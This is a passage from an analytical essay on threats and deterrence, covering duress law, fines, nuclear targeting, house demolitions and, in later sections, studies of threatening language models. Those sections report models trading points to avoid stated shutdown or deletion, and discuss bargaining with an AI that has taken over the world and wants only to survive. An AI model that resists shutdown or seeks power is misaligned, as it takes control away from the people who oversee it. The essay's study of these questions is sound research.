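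A purely subjective standard would also favor the most callous defendants. A man who cares nothing for strangers gives up nothing, by his own valuation, when he hurts one. Even the slightest threat would therefore count as coercing him, while a kinder man would have to show that he had faced something terrible.

In an older argument based on deterrence, Hobbes held that the law should excuse a man who breaks it in terror of immediate death, because the threat of punishment can't move him. Even if he will be executed for complying, he lives longer than if he refuses. Katz replies that this is often false, since a long prison sentence might well deter someone whom a gangster has threatened with less. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen disagreed with Hobbes, arguing that the law should be clearest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Hill, in *A Utilitarian Theory of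 Duress*, defends a modern version of Hobbes's view, on which duress excuses people whom punishment could not have deterred. On any such view, the state and the gangster are making competing threats, so both need to know what the defendant fears most.

A standard person's valuation does not settle every case. Katz discusses a hypothetical novelist, Frieda, who works in a jewellery shop. A thief steals the only manuscript of the novel she has been writing for seven years and threatens to destroy it unless she leaves the shop unlocked. Courts normally expect people to lose property rather than commit a crime. But ignoring what the manuscript means to her would mean treating it as a pile of paper, and Katz thinks it is not obvious how her case should be decided.

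According to the Attorney-General's Department's *10.2 Duress*, a defendant claiming duress under Australia's federal Criminal Code must reasonably believe that the threat is real, that he has no reasonable way to make it ineffective, and that committing the crime is a reasonable response. The Code does not restrict the kind of harm threatened or use the standard of a person of ordinary firmness. Frieda could at least argue her case under these rules, since a court would weigh what she stood to lose against what she helped the thief do.

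### Contracts signed under threat

English judges once expected people to show some courage when threatened into a contract. According to William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), a man could escape a promise he had made for fear of losing his life or a limb, but not one made for fear of a beating or of having his house burned down. Blackstone reasoned that the victim of a beating or a fire could recover damages afterwards, whereas no payment could make up for the loss of a life or a limb.

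Modern American law gives timid people much more protection. Under section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a victim can cancel a contract if an improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. The drafters deliberately left out the old requirement that the threat be enough to overcome a person of ordinary firmness. The first *Restatement*, of 1932, had already explained that weak and cowardly people most need protection, and that those who exploit them should not be able to use their victims' weakness as an excuse.

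This rule also mixes the two standards. Whether the threat made the victim agree depends on the actual victim, but whether she had a reasonable alternative depends at least partly on what other people would have done. If a supplier threatens to withhold parts that the buyer could easily get elsewhere, she can't cancel the contract, however frightened she was. The neurotic's alternatives are harder to judge. If he had no time to call for help, his only alternative was to endure the pat, which would have been reasonable for almost anyone else. Feinberg thinks he should get his goods back, which requires the court to consider that alternative as he saw it. Courts have not settled how far to adopt the victim's own view. Hill describes American civil law as divided and cites a 1957 New Jersey decision that rejected the objective test.

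Courts have also dealt with people who might have signed anyway. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), an Australian businessman had signed a deed buying out his company's former chairman, who had threatened to have him murdered, but he also had sound commercial reasons to sign. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases, held that he could escape the deed if the threats were one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them. The threatener had to prove that the threats had contributed nothing to the decision. Under such a rule Mother Teresa's gift would stand, but only because she could testify that the gun made no difference to her.

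Courts can give more weight to the threatened person's own valuation in contract cases than in criminal cases, because the loss from a cancelled contract usually falls on the person who made the threat, while the victim of an excused crime may have threatened nobody.

### Penalties announced to everyone

A judge in a duress case assesses one threat against one target after it was made, whereas a legislature that sets a penalty for theft threatens millions of people before it knows which of them will be tempted to steal.

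Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, observed that nominally the same punishment may not cause two people the same pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed 32 "circumstances influencing sensibility", among them health, strength, firmness of mind, wealth, sex, age, rank, education and climate. He wanted legislators and judges to allow for these differences, so that each offender would suffer about as much as the law intended for offenders of his kind.

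The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a fixed penalty that stopped deterring a rich man. Rome's oldest code of laws set the penalty for a minor assault at 25 copper coins, once a serious amount. By the time of the rich man, Lucius Veratius, it was trivial, and he amused himself by slapping free men in the face while a slave followed with a purse and paid each of them the legal sum. The magistrates eventually gave up the fixed penalty and appointed assessors to decide what each assault was worth.

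John Austin, a legal philosopher and follower of Bentham, would have said that Veratius was still under a command. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defined a command as a wish backed by an evil that the commander can and will inflict if the other person disobeys. William Paley had thought that an obligation required a violent motive. Austin replied that "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough, so a sanction still counts as one even if it is too feeble to change what anyone does.

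Austin thus separates the existence of a legal threat from its strength. His definition still requires *some* evil, and it is less clear what he should say about a man who would enjoy paying the fine. If the fine has to be an evil for that man in particular, the law commands everyone except him. It makes more sense to say that a legislature commands everyone by attaching something people generally dislike to the forbidden act, even if this does not motivate everyone to obey.

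### The same expected fine

The economist Gary Becker applied expected utility theory to crime in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). If *q* is the chance of punishment, *Y* what the offender has after a successful crime and *f* the fine, the expected utility of the crime is

*q* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *q*) × *U*(*Y*)

and he commits it if this is higher than the utility of staying honest. Becker included the offender's non-monetary gains in *Y*, so that a thrill or a grudge could count.

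Suppose a city can either catch 10% of offenders and fine them $1,000 or catch 1% and fine them $10,000. The expected fine is $100 under both policies, and the second is probably cheaper because it needs fewer police. The table shows the most that three people, who each have $10,000, would individually pay to avoid each risk. The risk-averse person has the same utility function as the risk-averse Bob. The risk-seeking person's utility is the square of his wealth, so each extra dollar is worth more to him than the last.

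| Attitude to risk | 10% chance of a $1,000 fine | 1% chance of a $10,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $100 | $100 |
| Averse | $104 | $261 |
| Seeking | $95 | $50 |

The rare, heavy fine would deter the risk-averse person from an offence worth $200 to him, but the common, light one would not. The risk-seeking person would commit an offence worth $75 to him under the heavy fine but not under the light one. A legislature therefore can't tell which policy deters more without knowing something about the risk attitudes of the people it wants to deter.

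Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this implies that offenders are risk-seeking, at least over the relevant range. That is a lot to infer about their tastes, because offenders who ignored chances as small as 1% would behave the same way whatever they thought about risk.

### Fines that depend on income

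Some countries adjust fines for wealth, one of the circumstances on Bentham's list. Finland has used day fines since 1921. The court or the police set the number of day fines according to the seriousness of the offence, and the offender's income determines the amount of each one. In the early 2000s, officials calculated that amount by subtracting €255 for basic living costs from the offender's monthly income after tax and dividing the rest by 60.

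An offender with €2,055 a month would therefore pay €30 per day fine, and one with €12,255 would pay €200. For an offence carrying 12 day fines, the first would owe €360 and the second €2,400. The best-known case is Anssi Vanjoki, a Nokia director whom the police caught riding his motorcycle at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Helsinki in 2001. His 14 day fines came to €116,000, because officials based them on a year in which he had earned about €14 million. He later showed that his income had fallen steeply, and a court cut the fine by about 95%.

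Day fines are still set by an objective standard, adjusted for income, which officials can look up. They resemble the duress rules that allow for a defendant's age and health but not for his courage. A miser and a spendthrift with the same salary pay the same amount, and so would the Bob who has vowed poverty if he earned that salary. Income can also be a poor measure of what people have, since a student with rich parents may have almost no income of her own. But it is a useful guide to how much a given fine will hurt someone, and it is harder to fake than distress.

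### Offenders with nothing left to take

Higher fines stop working when the offender can't pay them. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which concerns people who may cause accidents they can't fully pay for. Suppose a haulier must pay for any spill and could spend $5,000 on a safety device that would reduce the chance of a $1 million spill from 2% to 1%. If he has ample funds, the device would save him $10,000 on average, so he buys it. If he has only $100,000, he can't lose more than that, so the device would save him only $1,000 on average and he doesn't buy it.

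The same limit changes the comparison between the two fines. An offender who has $2,000 can pay a $1,000 fine in full, but a $10,000 fine will cost him only $2,000. His expected loss is $100 under the first policy and $20 under the second. An offender with no money has an expected loss of zero under both.

The penniless offender differs from the Bob who has vowed poverty, though neither minds the fine. The offender cares about money as much as anyone, but he ignores the fine because the state can't collect it, and he would start to fear it if he came into some money. He can also lose things other than money, and Shavell argued in a separate 1985 article that this helps to justify prison, since many offenders have far too little money for fines alone to deter them.

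Prison sentences also have a maximum. Levmore and Porat, in *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* (2017), consider robbers and kidnappers who threaten to do something worse if their victims refuse. If the penalty for kidnapping is already close to the maximum, a kidnapper has little more to lose by killing his hostage. The hostage's family can see this, so they find his threat more believable and are more inclined to pay. A severe penalty for making threats may therefore help threateners get their way. Levmore and Porat recommend a large gap between the penalties for making a threat and for carrying it out, which may mean a lower penalty for the threat. They also suggest a low penalty for threatening the same victim again after she has given in, because victims would then expect the blackmailer to come back and would see less point in paying him the first time. They advise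 caution in applying this second idea.

### How punishment feels

In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), the legal scholar Adam Kolber imagines two equally blameworthy offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who serve equal terms in identical conditions. Sensitive is in torment, while Insensitive finds prison unpleasant but tolerable. Kolber argues that their punishments are unequal, and that this should matter to anyone who thinks punishment should be proportional to blame or wants it to deter. He accepts that tailoring sentences to each prisoner might be too expensive, but he thinks this would only be a reason to put up with the inequality.

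Several defenders of retribution, the view that offenders should be punished because they deserve it, have rejected this account. Kenneth Simons replied in 2009 that retributivists can measure a sentence by the liberty it takes away. Dan Markel and Chad Flanders, in *Bentham on Stilts* (2010), treat punishment as a way for the state to condemn a crime, whether or not the offender is miserable. On views like these, a prisoner who stays calm throughout a ten-year sentence still loses ten years of liberty.

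Kolber answers in *Unintentional Punishment* (2012) that the state has to justify all the harm it knowingly causes, not only the harm it intends. A prison governor who puts a claustrophobic man in a tiny cell can't dismiss the man's panic as a side effect. This is persuasive up to a point, but the governor could respond by giving him a larger cell without changing his sentence. Kolber has shown that the state should take the panic into account, but critics could accept this and still deny that the panic is part of the punishment.

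Another objection is that if judges gave shorter sentences to people who found prison harder to bear, defendants would have a reason to exaggerate their distress. People used to luxury might also serve less time than people used to hardship for the same crime. A judge could try to limit exaggeration by counting only conditions that doctors can confirm, but accurate evidence would make this disparity worse.

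Deterrence also depends on how much people expect to suffer in prison, which can differ from what Kolber's prisoners feel once they are there. John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur argue in *Happiness and Punishment* (2009) that prisoners adapt to much of prison life, so a longer sentence adds less suffering than people expect. If Insensitive dreads prison as much as Sensitive does, the threat can deter him just as well, even though he would cope once he was there. The threat of the same sentence may deter him less the second time, because he knows he can bear it.

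## Learning what a target values: nuclear deterrence, suicide attacks and language models

A court that knows little about a defendant can judge by what a reasonable person would fear. A threatener who does the same may choose a penalty that this particular target doesn't mind, and the threat will fail. Knowing what the target values would help, but the target usually has good reason to hide it.

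### Br'er Rabbit's plea

In a folk tale that Joel Chandler Harris retold in his *Uncle Remus* stories, Br'er Fox has caught Br'er Rabbit and is deciding how to kill him. The rabbit says the fox may roast, hang, drown or skin him, but begs not to be thrown into the briar patch. The fox wants to hurt the rabbit as much as possible, so he throws him in. The rabbit, who grew up among briars, runs off unharmed.

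Anyone choosing a penalty for a threat has the same problem as the fox, although the fox made no demand and so was not making a threat. A plea is evidence of fear only if a rabbit who dreads briars is more likely to make it than a rabbit who likes them. Suppose the fox first thought there was a 50% chance that this rabbit dreaded briars. If both kinds of rabbit would plead, his estimate should still be 50% after he hears the plea.

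The fox does best to ignore the rabbit's plea, because no cleverer way of interpreting it would keep working. If foxes usually do whatever a rabbit begs them not to do, rabbits who like briars will beg and rabbits who dread them will keep quiet. A fox who understands this should take a plea as a sign that briars would be no punishment. But if foxes then spare rabbits who plead, the ones who dread briars will plead too, and foxes will again have a reason to fling them in. Neither response can last while the fox and the rabbit want opposite things and the rabbit loses nothing by pleading.

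Claims *not* to care are no more useful. The passer-by who would rather die than lose her purse could tell the robber so, but almost any passer-by would gain from being believed if she said the same. A threatener can learn more from what the target did before the threat (the fox could have found out where the rabbit lived) or from actions that would have required too great a sacrifice to be done for show.

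### From cities to command bunkers

American nuclear planners had to work out what would deter Soviet leaders, whose utilities Ellsberg could only estimate. In 1964 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, declared that the United States should threaten to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He was confident that losses on this scale would deter a deliberate attack. The political scientist Glenn Snyder had been less sure in 1961. He asked whether the prospect of losing two, ten or fifty cities would be enough, and said that nobody knew, although he guessed that the answer was nearer to ten. *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence* (Payne, 2023) traces how later Secretaries of Defense moved away from McNamara's policy, a change that Payne, who has worked on nuclear planning, strongly supports.

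James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense in 1974, changed the policy partly because he doubted the Soviets would believe that the United States would destroy their cities if they attacked an American ally. They would probably destroy American cities in response. The threatened penalty was enormous, but the Soviets might still have put the chance of punishment below their critical risk. Schlesinger instructed planners not to target civilians as such, and to focus on Soviet military forces, political control and the capacity to recover after a war.

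Harold Brown, who held the post under President Carter, put more weight on what the Soviet leaders cared about. He thought the United States had to judge what they valued most and be able to destroy it. His list included their nuclear and conventional forces, the hardened shelters protecting their command centres, and their own lives. Carter adopted this approach in Presidential Directive 59, signed in July 1980. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1986 that the Soviet leadership most valued "itself, its military power and political control capabilities", along with the industry it needed for war.

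A commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, had stated the principle in April 1983. In excerpts republished by NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, the commissioners describe deterrence as a set of beliefs in the minds of Soviet leaders, who have their own values and attitudes, and not "a mirror image of what would deter ourselves". They thought the Soviet leaders had shown by their actions that they most valued such things as command bunkers and missile silos. In 2018 American officials applied the same principle to North Korea. They judged that the survival of the Kim regime mattered most to the country, and warned that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime.

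Actions such as building bunkers are better evidence of what a target values than a plea is. Bunkers are expensive, and the Soviet Union is unlikely to have built them just to mislead American planners. But what people spend on protecting something also depends on how well they can protect it. A bunker might save some officials from a nuclear attack, but the Soviet Union could not have afforded enough concrete to save Moscow. Leaders who cared deeply about both the officials and the city could therefore have spent far more per person on protecting the officials.

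President Carter's advisers disagreed about what the Soviets feared. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) includes the minutes of an April 1979 meeting where they discussed what "really" deterred the Soviet leadership. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, agreed that it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, disagreed.

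The directive's drafters also believed that the Soviets thought they could win a nuclear war. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, suspected that this view relied too heavily on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that a Soviet analyst who read American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about the Americans. According to the National Security Archive, research since the Cold War suggests that he was right, and that Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory, believed neither side could win, and had little confidence that their country would survive.

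Even an accurate list of what the Soviet leaders valued might have been dangerous to act on. Shulman worried that aiming at leaders and command posts would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable, which by Ellsberg's reasoning could make them readier to strike first. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres. Carrying out the penalty the leaders feared most might leave nobody able to comply.

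Payne replies that the United States has openly threatened military targets for more than four decades with little or no sign that this has destabilised deterrence. That is some evidence against Shulman's worry, but it doesn't show which losses the Soviet leaders feared. They may never have intended to attack, and American plans changed less than the speeches did, because the war plan had always given priority to military targets, even when McNamara was talking about cities.

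Attacks on military targets would also have killed many civilians. Payne cites a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which estimated that about 1,300 weapons aimed at Russian forces would cause 11 to 17 million casualties, and that up to 192 weapons aimed at cities could cause nearly 60 million. Either attack would have given a leader something to fear, whether he cared only about his people or only about his army.

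This suggests threatening several things at once when it is unclear what the target values most. Suppose that Soviet leaders would gain 20 by attacking an American ally. One kind of leader would lose 80 if the United States destroyed his cities and 30 if it destroyed his forces, while for another kind these losses are reversed. If both think there is a 50% chance of retaliation, a threat to their forces alone creates an expected loss of 15 for the first and 40 for the second, so it deters only the second. A threat to both cities and forces creates an expected loss of 55 for either leader, so it deters both.

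However, adding cities may make the whole threat harder to believe. If the perceived chance of retaliation falls to 10%, the expected cost is only 11 and neither leader is deterred. Carter's directive was a compromise that aimed the first response mainly at military and control targets but kept options to attack industry in general, either promptly or later in the war.

Officials had other reasons for their choices. According to Payne, both parties rejected deliberately attacking civilians partly because it would violate the laws of war. Those who preferred to threaten cities argued that threatening them required fewer weapons and gave the Soviets less reason to fear a disarming first strike. So the change in policy is weak evidence that anyone had discovered what Soviet leaders valued.

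### Demolishing the houses of suicide attackers

A government can't punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, and the threat of death won't deter someone who has decided to die. But it can threaten something he will leave behind, as Genghis Khan threatened captives whom the defenders cared about. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in the autumn of 2000, the Israeli army demolished or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of people it suspected of helping to organise attacks. The army hoped to deter potential attackers who cared about their relatives' future.

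*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) tested whether punitive house demolitions worked. It used Israeli Security Agency reports on the 150 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between the start of the uprising and the end of 2005, including where each had lived. Records from the human rights organisation B'Tselem gave the date and place of 628 punitive demolitions. They also covered 1,172 "precautionary" demolitions in 2004 and 2005, nearly all in the Gaza Strip, in which the army cleared houses near borders, settlements and roads regardless of what the occupants had done.

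A simple comparison between districts would be misleading. Places such as Jenin and Nablus produced many attackers and therefore had many demolitions, which could make it look as if demolitions caused attacks. The researchers dealt with this by including fixed effects in their statistical model. A fixed effect for each district removes lasting differences between districts, and a fixed effect for each year removes differences between years that all districts shared. The model then asks whether a district produced fewer attackers than usual in the month after it had more demolitions than usual. It has the form

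expected attackers = exp(β × last month's demolitions + district effect + year effect + other factors)

With both kinds of fixed effect, the estimate of β was about −0.061. Since exp(−0.061) is 0.941, each extra demolition was associated with about 6% fewer attackers from that district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, about two demolitions, was associated with 11.7% fewer attackers. The estimate changed little when the researchers controlled for employment, schooling, age and other district characteristics.

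The effect is small in absolute terms. The average district produced about 0.15 attackers a month, and at that rate the estimate implies roughly one fewer attacker for every 115 houses demolished.

Precautionary demolitions showed the opposite pattern. An increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, was associated with a 48.7% increase in attackers. This result is much less secure, because it is statistically significant only if the analysis excludes Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border where the army demolished 619 houses in 2004 to create a buffer zone. There were also only 28 attackers in 2004 and 2005 combined.

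If the difference is real, it may be partly because the threat of punitive demolition implies a promise that families will keep their homes if nobody living there takes part in an attack. A precautionary demolition carries no such promise, so it gives people no reason to comply. Benmelech and colleagues think that indiscriminate demolitions radicalised people and increased support for armed groups. Families who had already lost their homes also had less to lose, though nobody can tell from the data how much this mattered.

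The effect of punitive demolitions was clear after one month, then shrank almost steadily towards zero over the next five. Demolitions in other districts of the same region had no significant effect. Both findings are puzzling if potential attackers were calculating the risk to their own family's house, because the army applied the policy in every district and did not drop it after a month. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been short-sighted. They also mention research suggesting that people who walk past a demolished house every day may feel a humiliation that makes them passive. In that case the demolitions would have reduced attacks without anyone weighing a penalty.

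The method could also have missed part of the deterrent effect. If the policy discouraged attackers equally in every district, the year effects would have absorbed much of the change. The 11.7% measures what happened after additional demolitions, and the effect of having the policy at all may be quite different.

The most serious doubt about causation is that the army may have taken other measures at the same time, such as arresting members of the group that had sent the attacker. Those arrests could have reduced attacks by removing the people who organised them. The researchers could allow for curfews and Palestinian deaths, but they had no figures for arrests by district. They tried leaving out the cases in which the army demolished a house in direct retaliation within a month of an attack, when it was most likely to be using other measures too, and the estimate barely changed. This makes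 it less likely that a general crackdown explains the result, though arrests could also have accompanied other demolitions.

Armed groups might also have chosen to lie low after an attack, just when demolitions were likely. Controlling for recent attacks made little difference to the estimate, and only 20 of the 628 demolitions came immediately after one. The timing of the rest depended largely on how long the army took to identify a suspect and get permission, which makes it somewhat random. But in the analysis of individual towns and villages with all controls included, the estimate was about the same size and no longer statistically significant. The study also covers only suicide attacks, so demolitions could have provoked other kinds of violence that it did not count.

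Human rights organisations objected to the policy whether or not it worked. They told Israel's Supreme Court that it was a war crime because it punished innocent people for what others had done. Israeli officials argued that it fell within an exception in the Fourth Geneva Convention that allows an occupying army to destroy property when military operations make this absolutely necessary. The court repeatedly declined to interfere.

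Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions "selective" because the army chose the houses of known offenders, but between six and seven people lived in the average house, and many of them had presumably done nothing. If the policy deterred attackers through their concern for their relatives, it did so by threatening people who had no say in the attacks. It would also have had the least influence on attackers who didn't care about their families.

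The attackers may not even have been the ones who responded to the threat. Israeli officials described cases in which relatives learned that someone had agreed to carry out a suicide attack and contacted the army to stop him, so that they could keep their house. The threat worked on the relatives in these cases, and the attacker himself may not have minded losing the house. Attacks could fall because attackers were deterred or because relatives intervened, so a fall is weak evidence of what suicide attackers value.

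### Threatening a language model

Some people threaten language models to try to get better answers. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that this tends to work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested the idea on five models, using 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question 25 times under each of nine conditions. Some conditions added a threat to punch the model, report it to the personnel department, kick a puppy or shut the model down. Others added an offer of a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars.

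Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect. Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, but nobody could have predicted which questions would change. The threat of shutdown came in an email, and two models did noticeably worse on the engineering questions because they discussed the email instead of answering. From the scores alone, an observer might have concluded that the threat had upset the models.

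The lack of an overall effect doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the threats, either. If a model is already answering physics questions as well as it can, a threat won't improve its answers. Testing for indifference requires a demand that the model can meet.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) used such a demand in an early study of nine models, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* Each model's goal was to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and it received the number of points it chose. The researchers then added to the prompt that choosing 3 would cause the model momentary pain, and varied the stated intensity. They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain, every model chose 3 every time. When the pain was rated from 1 to 10, three models mostly chose 3 at low levels and mostly gave up a point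 once the pain passed some threshold. Three others avoided 3 even when the stated pain was mildest.

A model could show this apparent critical point, where the penalty begins to outweigh the demand, without minding anything. It has learned from text in which people avoid pain, and may simply continue the pattern. Developers also train models to avoid anything that sounds harmful. One model refused to play at some levels, saying it would not encourage self-harm. Another gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain, perhaps because it misunderstood the scale.

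Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with outcomes that might matter more to an AI system, such as deletion, shutdown and reduced computing power. They tested eight models on six outcomes. Of the 48 combinations, only five showed a large and orderly change as the outcome became more severe, and 26 showed no trade-off. These results don't establish that the models were indifferent, because a model that didn't believe the prompt would have no reason to give up points to avoid deletion, even if it minded being deleted.

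The researchers also considered whether the models avoided shutdown only to score more points later. If so, telling the models that this was the final round should have removed the effect. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, possibly because the researchers collected only a fifth as many responses in this version.

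Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found internal activity in a small model, Gemma-2-9B, that distinguished prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure. By altering this activity, they could change how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. The activity could therefore affect the model's choice, but it might only reflect the words in the prompt.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether models would favour one option over another when the text gave them no reason to. They gave seven models passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While a model processed the passages about one zone, they added to its internal activity a pattern derived from descriptions of good and bad feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Five of the seven models reliably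 leaned towards the zone if the pattern had been positive and away from it if the pattern had been negative, although the text was identical in both cases.

The researchers also gave one model a tool for removing the pattern. It used the tool about 35% of the time under the strongest negative pattern and about 7% of the time under random patterns. In one exchange, it used the tool while denying that it had any personal experiences. A developer can train a model to say this, so the denial is poor evidence of what the model would act to avoid.

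But in the three models tested for this, the choice shifted about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya. The pattern may have marked the zone as bad for anyone, without the model having any concern for its own state. The experiment also contained no threat, and a model that removes a negative state once it is in one might still give up nothing when a prompt only warns of one.

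## Threats against agents with very different values

Nobody yet knows what, if anything, a language model minds. But even a threatener who knew all of a target's preferences might find that they don't fit the usual pattern, in which being left alone is better than complying and complying is better than the penalty. For targets like these, it is safest to write the condition for compliance without dividing by anything:

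*q* × (*a* − *b*) > *a* − *c*

As before, *a* is the target's utility if she refuses and nothing happens, *b* if she refuses and suffers the penalty, and *c* if she complies.

### Minding nothing, or only one thing

An agent that cares about nothing gives all three outcomes the same value. Both sides are then zero, so complying and refusing are equally good. The agent might still do what a robber wants, but his threat gives it no reason to.

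If an agent has some aims but is neutral about being switched off, *a* equals *b* and the left side is zero. It will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off, even if it is certain that the threatener will switch it off for refusing. But few agents with aims would be neutral about this, because an agent usually can't pursue its aims once it is off. Even if survival has no final value for an agent, meaning that the agent doesn't value it for its own sake, it may have instrumental value as a means to the agent's aims.

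The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. Threatening it with pain would be useless unless the pain slowed down its work. Suppose it has made 200,000 paperclips and expects to make 800,000 more. Somebody demands enough of its wire to make 100,000 paperclips and threatens to switch it off if it refuses. If utility is the number of paperclips, *a* is 1,000,000 (it refuses and stays on), *c* is 900,000 (it complies) and *b* is 200,000 (it refuses and is switched off). Its critical risk is therefore 100,000/800,000, or 12.5%.

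If another machine would take over the factory and make the same 800,000 paperclips, *b* would equal *a* and the threat would fail. If the replacement were faster, the paperclip maximiser would prefer to be switched off. The threatener could instead threaten to melt the existing paperclips. That threat alone would give a critical risk of 50%, since the machine would lose only 200,000 paperclips. Combined with a shutdown after which nobody replaced the lost production, it would give 10%.

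An agent that wants something to exist can lose only what it has or expects to get, so it is less exposed to threats than an agent that wants something not to exist. If a machine's only aim were to keep the number of staples as low as possible, anyone with some wire could threaten to make staples, and could make the threat worse by buying more wire.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) considers how people might bargain with an AI that had taken over the world. He proposes that humanity, if it eventually builds a safe superintelligence, should simulate young AIs taking over, so realistically that they can't tell the simulation from the real world. Each AI that spares the simulated humans would receive ten real planets. A paperclip maximiser that spares humanity therefore gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in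 such a simulation. If it values every planet equally and puts the chance that it is in a simulation at *p*, it should spare humanity when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11 (about 9%).

Matolcsi thinks people could demand more from an AI that wanted only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish some limited task. Such an AI would gain little from an extra planet but could lose everything it values if it were shut down. In his scheme, a simulated AI of this kind would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. Its chance of survival would be 50% if it merely left people unharmed and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily.

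Suppose an AI wants only to survive, and handing over power in the real world would reduce its chance of surviving from 100% to 98%. Merely leaving people unharmed would not reduce it. The AI should hand over power if 0.5 × *p* is greater than 0.02 × (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 4%. The paperclip maximiser needed more than twice that probability to give up a single planet.

Matolcsi presents his scheme as an offer. He opposes threatening an AI with the outcome it considers worst, mainly because he thinks this would be wrong even if the AI had no feelings. Most people would not think melting paperclips harmed anyone, so on his view a penalty can be objectionable just because it goes against what its target values.

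### When the penalty is a reward

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) says that he loves cold showers and that other people hate them. Threatening him with one would repeat the mistake Alice made with the Bob who had vowed poverty, who had more reason to refuse when her threat was more believable.

A threatener who discovers this can sometimes reverse the penalty as well. Alice could threaten to pay $10,000 into that Bob's account unless he washed her car. This might well frighten him, but carrying out the threat would cost her $10,000 instead of $500, so he would have more reason to doubt that she would.

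Parfit also imagines a man who wants to suffer great pain at some future time, though he knows that he will hate it and that it will bring him no enjoyment or relief from guilt. A threat today of torture next week would attract him, but once the torture began, he would want it to stop as much as anybody would. A deterrent threat against him would therefore fail, but a compellent one, in which the threatener starts the harm and offers to end it, could succeed.

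### Values that outrank everything else

Some people say that no threat could make them do a certain thing. Taken literally, this means they have an absolute priority, a value that outranks any amount of their other values. Suppose a curator cares about the survival of a medieval manuscript in this way. If a thief threatens to kill her unless she burns it, she will refuse even if she is certain he means it. But if he threatens to burn it unless she gives him all her savings, she will pay even if she thinks the chance that he would do it is only one in a billion.

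Her preferences violate continuity, so no single utility scale can represent them. Her best outcome is keeping both the manuscript and her savings, her middle outcome is keeping only the manuscript, and her worst is losing the manuscript. She prefers the middle outcome to any gamble that includes the worst, however small the chance. She has no point of indifference, so her critical risk is effectively zero.

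When the demand also endangers the manuscript, she has to compare the risk to it if she complies with the risk if she refuses. Suppose the thief wants her to move it to a damp cellar, where it has a 5% chance of rotting, and threatens to burn it if she refuses. She should move it if she thinks he is more than 5% likely to carry out the threat. Her savings and her life would matter only if the two risks were exactly equal.

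Such exact ties are rare, so a person with a true absolute priority would hardly ever act on anything else. The curator would have spent her savings on fire alarms before the thief arrived. People willing to die for a cause, including the suicide attackers discussed earlier, may still make trade-offs to protect other things, such as their families' homes. Most people who say that nothing could move them probably have a strong but ordinary preference. If the curator valued the manuscript a billion times as much as her savings, she would still refuse to burn it to save her life, unless she valued her life even more. But she would not spend her savings to remove a risk to the manuscript of less than one in a billion.

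### When there is no critical risk

A target may be unable to say how bad the demand is compared with the penalty. Suppose somebody threatens to break a pianist's hands unless she betrays her brother to his enemies. On a scale where being left alone is worth 100 to her and broken hands 0, betraying him is worth 70 on some ways of weighing her career against her loyalty and only 40 on others. No way of weighing them seems to her more accurate than the rest.

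Her critical risk is 30% if betrayal is worth 70, and 60% if it is worth 40. However she weighs the two, refusing is better below 30% and complying is better above 60%. Between 30% and 60%, her preferences don't settle what she should do. This differs from indifference. If she were indifferent at 45%, a rise to 50% would make her comply, but she may remain just as torn.

Standard decision theory rules this out by assuming that preferences are complete. But in *Responses* (2017), Parfit said he went further than most philosophers in claiming that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. If he was right, the pianist might be thinking clearly.

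Ellsberg's paradox raised the possibility of a bank teller having no definite *q* because he had no idea what was in the robber's glass. The pianist could know *q* exactly and still have no definite threshold to compare it with. Making the threat against her somewhat more believable, or somewhat worse, may therefore have no effect.

### Pascal's mugging

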